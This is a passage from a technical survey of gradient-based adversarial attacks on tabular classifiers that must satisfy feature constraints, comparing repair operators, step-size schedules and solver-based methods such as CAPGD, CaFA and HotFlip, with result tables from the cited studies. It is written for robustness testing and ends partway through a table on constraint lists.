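Penalties push an attack towards the valid set, but the attack often stops slightly short of it. A repair changes the invalid vector into a valid one, either after every step or once at the end. The repair usually doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can undo the change in the predicted class.

### Overwriting a feature

Many rules require one feature to equal a formula in the others. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues defined a repair operator that overwrites this feature with the value the formula gives. When a step raises the earlier loan to 10,500, the operator sets the instalment to 348.75, so the rule holds exactly.

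They tested the operator by removing it from CAPGD, a later version of C-PGD with an adaptive step size. These are the robust accuracies of five networks on the Lending Club loans:

| Network | Repair after every step | No repair after each step |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 27.1% | 38.3% |
| RLN | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| VIME | 2.6% | 17.9% |
| STG | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| TabNet | 6.3% | 30.4% |

Repair made no noticeable difference on the phishing addresses or the intensive-care data, and the attack failed on the botnet data with or without repair. The phishing rules are inequalities (a hostname can't be longer than the whole address) and if-then conditions, so the repair operator has nothing to overwrite.

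Overwriting can also move an attack away from the decision boundary. The invented loan classifier from the discussion of penalties has the score 3i − 2l − 0.94. In its units the instalment formula is i = l, and the loan starts at l = i = 1 with a score of 0.06. A larger loan and a smaller instalment both lower the score, so a sign step of 0.01 gives l = 1.01 and i = 0.99. The repair then overwrites i with 1.01, and the score rises to 0.07. After ten such steps the score is 0.16, farther from the boundary than at the start.

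A penalty doesn't help, because the repaired record satisfies the formula and the penalty's slope there is zero. Substituting the formula into the score before differentiating fixes the problem. With i replaced by l, the score becomes l − 0.94, and the gradient step correctly reduces the loan. On the real loans, repair clearly helped more than it hurt, but an attack that differentiated through it might have done better.

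### Budget first or rules first

A repair can push a record outside the displacement budget, and projecting it back can break the rules again. Whether that happens depends on the norm. An ℓ2 projection shortens the whole displacement, moving the record in a straight line towards the original. The original and the repaired record are both valid, so if the valid set is convex, the projected record between them is valid too.

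An ℓ∞ projection clips each feature separately, so it can break a fixed ratio between features. Suppose feature a must always change by twice as much as feature b. The change (2, 1) satisfies this rule, but with a budget of 1.5 per feature, clipping turns it into (1.5, 1), which doesn't. Multiplying the whole change by 0.75 instead gives (1.5, 0.75), which satisfies both the rule and the budget.

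The result of repairing the clipped change depends on which feature the repair overwrites. If it recalculates a from b, the result is (2, 1) again, which is outside the budget, and the next clip restarts the cycle. If it recalculates b from a, the result is (1.5, 0.75), which satisfies both the rule and the budget. Alternating between clipping and moving to the nearest point that obeys the rule also works, but the change in a only approaches 1.5 without reaching it, going from 2 to 1.6, 1.52 and 1.504.

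Both kinds of projection preserve range limits, since they move every feature towards its original value, but either can break a rule whose valid set is non-convex. For example, a lender may offer only 36-month and 60-month terms, which scaling turns into 0 and 1. If an attack changes the term from 36 to 60 months, projection with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 shrinks that change and leaves a term of at most 40.8 months, which the lender doesn't offer.

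Simonetto and colleagues describe C-PGD in two papers, which give projection and repair in opposite orders. In the 2021 paper, repair comes first, so the record always stays within the budget but may break a rule. In the 2024 paper, projection comes first, so the repaired equalities hold but the record may end up outside the budget. With a repair that picks the nearest permitted loan term, the 2021 order can leave the term at 40.8 months, while the 2024 order returns it to 36. Testers who reimplement C-PGD may therefore get different results depending on which paper they follow.

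Neither order creates false successes if the tester checks the final record. The 2024 evaluation code accepts a final record only if it is misclassified, satisfies the constraints and lies within the budget. The wrong order can still lose changes that a better method of returning to the valid set would have preserved.

### Steps that rounding cancels

Rounding to whole numbers, the most common repair, can stall an attack whose step size is too small. If the attack rounds after every step, rounding undoes any change of less than half a unit. The next step starts from the same point, usually with the same gradient, so its change is undone too.

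Suppose an attack may raise a count by up to 5 and takes 20 steps, all in the same direction:

| Step size, in units of the count | Total change, rounding after every step | Total change, rounding once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.625 | 5 | 5 |

The step of 0.25 is ε/T, the smallest that can cover the budget in T steps, but rounding after each step cancels it completely. The step of 0.625 comes from the common rule α = 2.5ε/T. It works, but rounding turns each step into a full unit, so the count reaches its limit after 5 steps instead of 8. With rounding, an attack can move a count by at most min(ε, T × round(α)), where round(α) is α rounded to the nearest whole number.

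This failure is easy to miss in a record with mixed features, because the continuous features keep moving and the loss keeps rising while the counts stay frozen. The tester believes the attack covers the whole record when it covers only part of it.

Rounding only once, at the end, lets small steps add up. But the attack then computes its gradients at fractional records, and the final rounding may undo the change, as in the fraud-detector example. An attack can avoid both problems by keeping an unrounded running total from step to step while running the classifier only on rounded records.

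### Why a solver at the end wasn't enough

In their 2021 solver experiment, Simonetto and colleagues repaired the records only after PGD had finished. Gurobi, a mathematical optimisation solver, found a valid record within the budget for all of the botnet records but few of the loan applications, and none of the repaired records kept the flipped classification.

The fraud-detector example shows how a solver can undo a flip. The score is 3a + 4b − 24.1, the account starts at 0.9, and a + b must stay constant. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, PGD changes (a, b) by (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the score to −1.6, well past the boundary. The solver correctly returns the nearest change that keeps the sum constant, (+0.05, −0.05), but this gives a score of 0.85. Nearly all of PGD's reduction in the score came from changing a + b, which the constraint forbids.

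The loan failures are harder to explain. Simonetto and colleagues write that the solver could not find an optimal solution within the allowed distance. But the original application satisfies every constraint and lies at distance zero, so there was always a valid record within the budget. The solver probably had difficulty searching for one. Seven of the ten relations in the loan data are non-linear, compared with 34 of the 360 in the botnet data, where the solver always succeeded.

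The experiment therefore shows that a solver can't make an attack succeed if the attack ignored the constraints. A solver might still work after an attack that violates fewer constraints, because it would have less to change.

### CaFA

Ben-Tov and colleagues built CaFA on this idea. It learns relations between features from data, runs a version of PGD designed for tabular data, then uses a solver to repair only the violations that remain.

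The learned rules are denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. CaFA mines them from the training data and allows exceptions in up to 1% of pairs, so that a few faulty records don't cause a useful rule to be rejected. It then holds one record of the pair constant, which turns the rule into a condition on the altered record alone. For example, if the constant record is a web page with 100% empty links and no external ones, the rule might become "no page has 100% empty links and any external links". The experiments use 5,000 such rules per dataset.

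The attack itself, TabPGD, starts at a random point within the budget and repeats these operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and take a sign step, scaled to the range of each feature.
2. Leave continuous features as they are and round integer features.
3. For each categorical feature, add the new gradient to a running total and choose the category with the largest total.
4. Clip every feature to its permitted range, then to the budget.
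5. Stop as soon as the label flips.

The running total solves the rounding problem for categories, because small preferences accumulate until one category overtakes another. The published description doesn't explain how small steps survive rounding for integers. The budget is 1/30 of a feature's range, and each step is a hundredth of the budget, or 1/3000 of the range. According to the text, TabPGD rounds to the nearest integer, which would cancel the step for every integer feature with a range below 1,500. Only the random start could then move such a feature. The pseudocode appears to round up instead, which would turn even the smallest upward move into a whole unit and cancel small downward moves.

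The order of operations also matters. For a count with a range of 45, the budget is 1.5. If TabPGD raises the count by 2 and then clips the increase to the budget, the count is no longer a whole number. Anyone reimplementing the attack should check how the released code handles these cases.

An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of altered features. It runs TabPGD up to 30 times and, after each run, freezes the feature with the lowest score. A feature's score is its gradient entry multiplied by its change and divided by its range.

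In the last step, CaFA uses the solver Z3 to repair the altered record. Z3 may change only a chosen subset of features, starting with the least constrained. CaFA uses a binary search to find the smallest subset, up to half of the features, that lets Z3 satisfy all the rules. Z3 runs without checking the classifier's output, so CaFA preserves the changed prediction only indirectly, by changing as little as possible.

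### What the solver gained and lost

Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked neural networks on three datasets: phishing pages, a bank's marketing calls and personal incomes. The table shows the share of test records that had the wrong label and satisfied the mined rules after each attack:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
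| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD, no solver | 19.3% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| TabPGD, then solver | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then solver | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

On the phishing data, the solver raised the share of TabPGD's records that satisfied the rules from 19.4% to 88.5%, while the share that was misclassified fell from 99.8% to 78.5%. The 69-point gain in validity was worth the 21-point drop in misclassification. Stopping the attack at the first label flip may have contributed to the drop, since a repair can easily push a record that has barely crossed the decision boundary back over it.

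After plain PGD, the same solver failed in both ways that Simonetto and colleagues had seen. On the phishing data, it made only 6.5% of the records satisfy the constraints. On the bank data, it made about half of them satisfy the constraints, but the share with the wrong label fell from 100% to 30.9%. The attack used before the solver therefore matters at least as much as the solver itself.

The comparison with C-PGD is less informative. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave PGD and C-PGD a budget of 100 and steps of 1, values they chose to maximise each attack's success, while TabPGD could move an ordered feature by only 1/30 of its range. They also reduced the weight of C-PGD's penalty to 0.1. The results show that CaFA succeeds with small changes, but not how C-PGD would do under the same limit.

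CWL0 reduces the number of features altered. On the phishing data, successful records had an average of 5.5 of their 10 features altered without it and 3.1 with it, counting the solver's changes. MoEvA2 altered only 2.0, but its largest change averaged 20% of a feature's range, compared with 2% or less for CaFA. CWL0 also raised the share of phishing records that satisfied the rules before any repair to 49.6%, from 19.4% for TabPGD alone. Yet the version without CWL0 succeeded more often after the solver, because it had flipped slightly more labels before the repair and lost fewer of them during it.

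Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of mined rule, which requires a record to match a given list of values in at least one feature. TabPGD with CWL0 satisfied these rules more often, and the solver raised its success rate on the phishing data from 77.7% to 87.6%.

In their timing test on one record at a time, CaFA was roughly as fast as PGD and much faster than the attacks with comparable success. The solver took most of the extra time, and CWL0 reduced the solver's time by altering fewer features, which left less to repair.

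A later study shows how easily the effect of a repair can be misread. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* ran CaFA on the same three kinds of data and reported accuracy only on the records that satisfied the rules at each stage. For a neural network and a budget of 0.03, the results were:

| Data | Before the attack | After TabPGD | After the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8% | 46.7% | 38.1% |
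| Bank | 87.8% | 89.5% | 80.8% |
| Income | 84.3% | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The solver seems to strengthen the attack, and TabPGD seems to improve the network's accuracy on the bank data. Both effects probably come from which records are counted. The records that still satisfy the rules after TabPGD tend to be those it changed least, and the network classifies many of them correctly. The solver brings heavily altered records back into the count. These percentages therefore aren't robust accuracies in the usual sense.

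### Refinement with a diffusion model

A solver can satisfy a rule exactly, but it may handle non-linear equations poorly. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. It treats the altered record as a noisy version of a valid one. Its method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a few denoising steps. After each denoising step, it moves the record slightly in the direction that reduces the constraint violation fastest.

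They measure the violation by Φ, the sum of the squared errors in six relations between loan features. The length of the correcting move is

γ = (d cos θ + λΦ‖∇Φ‖) / (1 + λ‖∇Φ‖²),

where d is the distance from the current record to the diffusion model's estimate of the clean one, θ is the angle between the direction of that estimate and the correcting direction, and λ sets the weight of the constraints. Dogoulis and colleagues found that λ close to zero usually worked well, which leaves γ = d cos θ. The size of the remaining violation then has no effect on the size of the correction. They describe the correction as softer when the two directions disagree, but if θ exceeds 90°, γ becomes negative and the move increases the violation.

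They compared four attacks on a loan classifier:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF reduced accuracy more than PGD or C-PGD and came much closer to satisfying the relations. But a record is valid only if its violation is zero, up to rounding error, and an average of 1.8 doesn't show how many records were valid. A few large errors could account for most of CAPGD's average. Dogoulis and colleagues don't say whether they counted invalid records as failed attacks. If they didn't, a tester can't compare these accuracies with those in the CAPGD paper, or infer a valid success rate from the two columns.

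They also tested the method on predicting voltages in a power grid, a problem without an attacker. In a 14-node grid, refinement reduced the largest imbalance in active power from 111 to 14.5 megawatts on average, but the power-flow equations require an imbalance of zero.

The method needs a starting point close to the data. It also needs constraints with a usable gradient, so whole numbers and categories require a separate repair. The denoising pulls records towards typical training data, which can exclude unusual but valid records. An exact repair at the end might work well because the remaining errors are small, but Dogoulis and colleagues don't report trying one.

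### When the smallest change is one edit

Categories and characters can't change by small amounts, but an attack can still take a continuous step and then pick the nearest permitted value. Ben-Tov and colleagues do this for TabNet, a network that represents each category by a list of numbers called an embedding. They move the embedding along the gradient and choose the category whose embedding is closest to the result. If the step is too short, the closest category is still the current one, so they search for the step size that works best.

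An attack can instead start with the permitted changes. It lists the valid neighbours of the current input and estimates how much each would change the score, by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the neighbour and the current input. It then moves to the neighbour with the best estimate.

This solves the fraud-detector example in one step. The smallest changes that keep the values whole and their sum constant are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The gradient is (3, 4), so the estimated changes in score are 3 − 4 = −1 and −3 + 4 = +1. The attack applies (+1, −1), which lowers the score from 0.9 to −0.1 and flips the label while keeping the record valid.

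Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, apply the same principle to text. Their classifier reads each character as a one-hot vector. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The first-order estimate of the resulting rise in loss is therefore

(gradient entry for b) − (gradient entry for a),

with both entries taken at the position of the swap. If they are 1.1 and 0.2, the estimated rise is 0.9. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps, and a single gradient computation gives an estimate for all of them. Testing each swap directly would take 13,800 runs of the classifier.

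HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of character swaps, because they shift every later character in the word one place to the right or left. These edits change more entries than a single swap, which by itself would tend to give them larger estimates, so HotFlip divides each estimate by the length of the change, √(2N) for N swaps.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant from one character to the other, but a full swap is a large step, so HotFlip recomputes the gradient after every edit. It also uses beam search to keep several promising versions of the text after each edit (ten in the experiments) instead of only the best one.

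The displacement budget becomes a maximum number of edits, r. Each iteration makes one edit, so after r iterations the result is at most r edits from the original. The attacker has no step size to choose, and no clipping or rounding can cancel a step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news items into four topics, and allowed it to edit up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. When success required only more than 50% confidence, the attack edited 4.18% of the characters on average. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" alone changed the predicted topic from world news to science and technology.

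Their unusual validity rule for character edits requires each edit to produce a word that is *not* in the vocabulary. A misspelling usually leaves the meaning clear, while a different real word might change it. Human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the original items to 85.71% on the altered ones.

Swapping whole words required stricter rules. The new word had to have an embedding similar to the old one's and be the same part of speech, and the attack couldn't replace common function words or substitute another form of the same word. On a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, the classifier misjudged a negative review after "good" became "terrific". They take the low number as a sign that such attacks are less of a threat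 to word-level models. But the rules left few words to choose from, so the low number reflects the small size of the valid set as much as the classifier's resistance to attack.

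## Adaptive steps and growing budgets under constraints

Penalties and repairs help an attack stay valid, but it also has to move the input far enough to change the predicted label. CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD) adjusts its step size to do this. In the 2024 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on phishing addresses was 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD, with the same displacement budget and number of iterations per run.

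### C-PGD's shrinking steps

C-PGD's step size shrinks on a fixed schedule. In a run of K iterations, numbered from k = 0, it is

α = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k/⌊K/7⌋⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The first steps are a tenth of the budget, and the step size becomes ten times smaller after every ⌊K/7⌋ iterations. A run of 700 iterations, for example, takes 100 steps at each of seven sizes.

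The 2024 experiments allowed C-PGD only ten iterations. Since 10/7 rounds down to 1, each step size lasts for one iteration. The step sizes are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on, which add up to about 0.11ε. If the gradients have length 1, the reach rule limits C-PGD to 11% of its ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so no record could move farther than about 0.056.

The 2021 formula by Simonetto and colleagues uses sign steps, which go farther because a sign step that changes n features has an ℓ2 length of √n times the step size. But even if every step moved all 63 phishing features, each always in the same direction, the total ℓ2 displacement would be only 0.88ε. On the loan data, where 28 of the 47 features can change, it would be 0.59ε.

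Longer runs don't have this problem. The 2021 experiments used 1,000 iterations, and their steps add up to nearly 16ε on the same schedule. That may be why C-PGD had some success on the loan data in 2021 but no measurable effect in 2024, despite a larger budget. The networks also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Simonetto and colleagues suspected four other weaknesses in C-PGD. Its schedule ignores whether the attack is making progress, and a predefined schedule may be a poor choice in any case. The attack also doesn't check the constraints between iterations, and it starts only from the original record. Simonetto and colleagues don't mention reach, but running C-PGD with ten steps of ε/4 would be an easy test of how much it matters. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave TabPGD 100 steps of ε/100, exactly enough to cover the budget from the original record.

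### How CAPGD chooses its steps

CAPGD maximises the same objective as C-PGD, the classification loss minus the penalties. One run works as follows:

1. Set the step size α to 2ε, take a gradient step from the starting record and project the result back into the budget.
2. In each later iteration, take the same kind of step from the current record xᵗ to a provisional record z.
3. Combine this move with the previous one: xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹)).
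4. Repair xᵗ⁺¹ by overwriting each feature that an equation determines.
5. Save the record if its objective is the highest so far.
6. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, decide whether to halve α.
7. At the end, return the saved record.

CAPGD runs this search twice, starting once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. The second run may still succeed if every good point near the original is invalid.

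At a checkpoint, CAPGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the objective.
- The previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best objective hasn't improved since then.

The second rule detects cycles. An attack could gain a little in three steps out of four, lose the whole gain in the fourth, and repeat this indefinitely without breaking the first rule.

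Anyone who implements CAPGD should follow the formulas and pseudocode, because the main text describes the first rule backwards. In that description, the attack halves its step when at least 75% of the steps succeeded, which would slow it down when it is progressing well. The preprint by Simonetto and colleagues also misprints the momentum term (the part that reuses the previous move) as xᵗ − xᵗ⁺¹, which would make the new record depend on itself. The published version corrects this misprint.

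The checkpoints come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations, rounded up. They get closer together so that the attack first explores with large steps and then refines its best results. In a ten-iteration run, the intervals between checkpoints are at most three steps long. Two successes out of three are only 67%, so a single step that fails to raise the objective halves α. With 100 iterations, the first interval has 22 steps, and five of them can fail without the success rate falling too low.

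The single-feature example from the discussion of step size shows the difference between the two attacks. The budget is 0.1, and the loss peaks when the feature is 0.065 above its original value. Assume that the loss falls equally fast on both sides of the peak and that no constraints apply:

| Iteration | C-PGD: displacement | CAPGD: step size | CAPGD: displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
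| 1 | 0.011 | 0.2 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.2 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.070 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

C-PGD stops far short of the peak. A fixed step of 0.2 jumped back and forth between the two edges, but CAPGD's momentum stops this in iteration 1, and halving the step size then narrows the search. CAPGD returns the best point it found, from iteration 7, which is about 0.005 from the peak. Even if CAPGD halved its step size at every checkpoint, its ten steps would add up to almost 11ε.

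Most of this scheme comes from Auto-PGD, an attack on image classifiers introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. CAPGD adds the penalties and the repair. Auto-PGD also returns to its best point whenever it halves the step, so that the finer search takes place around the best candidate. CAPGD's published pseudocode omits this return.

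### Progress is not the same as validity

The objective includes the penalties, so a step that raises the classification loss but badly violates an inequality constraint can count as a failure. Two such steps in a row can shrink the step size even though the classifier is getting closer to predicting the wrong label.

CAPGD uses the same objective to choose which record to return, so it can discard a valid success. Suppose one record flips the label, satisfies every rule and has a loss of 2.7. A later record has a loss of 3.0 and a total penalty of 0.1, so its objective is 2.9. CAPGD returns the later record, and the tester counts the attack as a failure because that record breaks a rule. Separately saving the best valid record that flips the label would prevent this.

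The pseudocode also has two gaps in its repairs. It doesn't repair the record after the first step, yet CAPGD returns that record if no later one has a higher objective. The repair also goes through the equations only once, so if it sets a debt-to-income ratio and then overwrites total debt, the ratio is wrong again. Either gap could help explain the large violations CAPGD left in the loan experiment by Dogoulis and colleagues, since a complete repair of the equations would have left none.

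*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD to attack models pre-trained for use on many different tables. CAPGD's repair operator enforces equations but doesn't ensure that other relations between features hold. The paper therefore overstates the repair when it describes it as projecting each record back into the space that satisfies the constraints.

### How much CAPGD gained

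Simonetto and colleagues compared the two attacks on five networks. These are the robust accuracies:

| Network | Phishing, C-PGD | Phishing, CAPGD | Loans, C-PGD | Loans, CAPGD | Intensive care, C-PGD | Intensive care, CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 91.9% | 10.9% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| RLN | 92.8% | 12.6% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 77.3% | 61.8% |
| VIME | 90.7% | 56.3% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 71.5% | 51.4% |
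| STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 77.5% | 65.1% |
| TabNet | 88.5% | 19.3% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 76.0% | 10.2% |

Neither attack had any effect on the botnet data. On the other three datasets, CAPGD was stronger in every case. The largest difference was on loans, where RLN seemed unaffected by the other attack but failed almost completely under CAPGD. STG was the most robust model on all three. It learns which features to ignore, so an attack may have fewer useful features to change.

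Across all networks and datasets, CAPGD found valid flips for 6,597 inputs on which the other gradient attacks failed. C-PGD succeeded on 132 inputs and LowProFool, an earlier gradient attack on tabular data, on three, and CAPGD succeeded on all of these too. LowProFool took 20,000 steps of 0.001, so it could probably move inputs far enough. It more likely failed because it doesn't support categories, whole numbers or relations between features.

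### Which parts of CAPGD matter

To find out what each part contributes, Simonetto and colleagues removed them one at a time. The results for TabNet differ sharply between datasets:

| Version of CAPGD | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Without adaptive steps | 34.4% | 7.3% | 42.3% |
| Without the random start | 29.7% | 10.8% | 17.5% |
| Without the start from the original | 27.6% | 33.1% | 20.7% |
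| Without repair after each step | 19.2% | 30.4% | 10.1% |

Removing adaptive steps weakened the attack most on the intensive-care data, where robust accuracy rose by 32.1 points. On the loan data, removing them hardly changed the result for TabNet but raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 27.1% to 44.4%. Repair after each step mattered mainly on the loan data, as it did for the other networks.

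Adaptive steps explain only part of CAPGD's lead over C-PGD. Without them, CAPGD still reduced TabTransformer's robust accuracy on phishing addresses to 34.6%, compared with 91.9% for C-PGD. The random start can't explain the rest on its own, because CAPGD without it still reduced robust accuracy to 12.6%. Repair had no effect on that dataset. A plausible explanation is that CAPGD's steps were large enough to use the budget, but the paper doesn't give the step size that replaced the adaptive one.

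That missing detail matters because the benefit of an adaptive step depends on the fixed step it is compared with. The image experiments compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without momentum. With the standard cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 defended models. But average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. That gap is less than one percentage point, so a poorly chosen fixed step may explain part of the 32-point difference on the intensive-care data.

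Both starting points help, but the original record seems to help slightly more. In ten of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, leaving out the botnet data, removing the start from the original weakened CAPGD more than removing the random start did. Removing either one also halves the number of attempts, so some loss is expected. The original has the advantage of already being valid. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues gave the same reason for starting their genetic search, MoEvA2, from copies of the original, which had worked better than random records in preliminary tests.

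### A gradient attack followed by a search

CAPGD is fast but misses some valid flips that a slower search can find. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) therefore combined C-PGD, CAPGD and MoEvA2 into a single attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). The 2024 version drops C-PGD, which had found nothing that CAPGD missed. It runs CAPGD on every input, then runs MoEvA2 only where CAPGD failed.

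| Network and data | Robust accuracy: CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Time: CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1 s | 75 s | 17 s |
| STG, phishing | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2 s | 90 s | 73 s |
| VIME, loans | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 s | 49 s | 13 s |
| TabNet, intensive care | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5 s | 77 s | 25 s |

CAPGD achieved a lower robust accuracy than the genetic search MoEvA2 in 10 of the 15 combinations, including all five on the intensive-care data, and took a small fraction of the time. This undermines the conclusion, suggested by C-PGD's failures, that gradient attacks are far inferior to genetic search under constraints. However, CAPGD's advantage depends on how long the genetic search runs, and MoEvA2 had only 100 generations here.

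### More iterations

Simonetto and colleagues then varied the number of CAPGD iterations within CAA from 5 to 100, while MoEvA2 kept its 100 generations. With a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Network and data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME, phishing | 52.3% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 46.3% |
| TabNet, phishing | 13.8% | 11.0% | 9.3% | 10.5% |
| STG, loans | 54.5% | 53.6% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
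| TabTransformer, intensive care | 49.6% | 45.9% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| TabNet, intensive care | 8.9% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The largest improvement from 10 to 100 iterations was 3.7 points, for TabNet on the intensive-care data. The reach rule predicts small gains here because CAPGD's first step is already long enough to cross the budget, so extra iterations can only refine the search. CAPGD itself gains more from extra iterations than these results show, because MoEvA2 finds some of the flips that a shorter CAPGD run misses.

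Longer searches sometimes had a larger effect. Increasing MoEvA2's generations from 100 to 1,000 reduced VIME's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 49.5% to 28.5%. On the loan data, however, TabTransformer's robust accuracy fell from 10.6% at 50 generations to 7.9% at 100, then rose to 10.5% at 1,000.

A longer search can do worse because MoEvA2 keeps a population of limited size. When many candidates are equally good compromises between its three goals, it has to discard some, possibly including a valid flip. Simonetto and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the experiment with a population ten times as large. The success rate then rose steadily with the number of generations, but the attack took 3.4 times as long. Storing each valid flip as soon as it appears would solve the problem with less computation.

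### Larger budgets

The budget had a much stronger effect than the number of gradient iterations. Simonetto and colleagues again used CAA, so these robust accuracies are the joint result of CAPGD and the evolutionary search:

| Network and data | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 31.5% | 8.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| STG, phishing | 81.4% | 58.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
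| TabTransformer, loans | 23.8% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| RLN, loans | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| VIME, loans | 17.0% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| STG, loans | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| TabNet, loans | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| RLN, intensive care | 69.8% | 60.9% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| TabNet, intensive care | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

Increasing the budget up to 1.0 almost always made the attack stronger. At 5.0, the attack became weaker on the loan data for four of the five networks, though the change for RLN was negligible. It also became weaker at 5.0 for TabNet on the intensive-care data.

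The networks can't have become more robust, because every valid flip within a distance of 1.0 is also within 5.0. A perfect attack would therefore succeed at least as often with the larger budget. For at least 10.4% of the loans in STG's test, CAA found a valid flip at 1.0 but failed to find one at 5.0.

A budget of 5.0 is very large on this scale. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible ℓ2 distance is the square root of the number of features, or 6.86 for the 47 loan features. The budget is therefore about 73% of the maximum for the loans, 63% for the phishing data and 37% for the intensive-care data. Even successful attacks mean little at such distances because, as Simonetto and colleagues pointed out in 2021, with a large enough budget a genuine record from the other class would count as an adversarial example.

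In the 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues attribute invalid results at large budgets to conflicting constraints. In the loan data, each feature ranges from its minimum to its maximum in the training set. Suppose the maxima are 40,000 for the loan amount, 2.5% for the monthly interest rate and 1,500 for the instalment. A 36-month loan with the largest amount and the highest rate needs an instalment of 1,698. The repair would push the instalment out of its range, and clipping it to 1,500 would break the formula. Such a conflict is rare after small changes to an ordinary loan but can easily arise after large ones.

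Another possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that CAPGD's first step and random start both grow with the budget. At ε = 5.0, the first step has a nominal length of 10, more than the distance between any two loan records. A uniformly random point within the budget typically lies near the budget's edge, so it shifts each loan feature by an average of about 0.7, compared with 0.07 at ε = 0.5. Both the first step and the random start therefore take CAPGD far from the valid record it was given, and ten iterations may be too few to get back. The effect would be greatest on the loan data, because most of its relations are non-linear.

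The evolutionary search is a less likely cause. It starts from copies of the original, and in its 2021 description the budget only determines which candidates count as successes. Raising the budget therefore shouldn't turn any success into a failure, apart from random variation between runs. CAPGD had probably found the lost flips at 1.0, but confirming this would require separate results for CAPGD.

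A tester can avoid the reversal by running the attack at increasing budgets and keeping every valid flip found at smaller ones. STG's robust accuracy on the loans at ε = 5.0 would then be at most 38.5%, not 48.9%. Testing small budgets is as important as testing large ones. RLN's robust accuracy on the loans was already 0.0% at 0.25, the smallest budget in the sweep, so these results can't show the smallest change that defeats it.

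## How validity is checked, and what the checks miss

Testers can't compare an altered record with everything that might exist, so they check it against a list of constraints, and every valid success rate depends on that list. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a list sound if it rejects every impossible record and complete if it accepts every real one. A list can lack either property.

Suppose an attack flips the labels of all 100 records it alters and stays within the budget, but only 30 of the altered records could really exist. Three lists would give these (invented) results:

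| Constraint list | Possible records accepted, of 30 | Impossible records accepted, of 70 | Measured valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 40 | 70% |
| Accurate | 30 | 0 | 30% |
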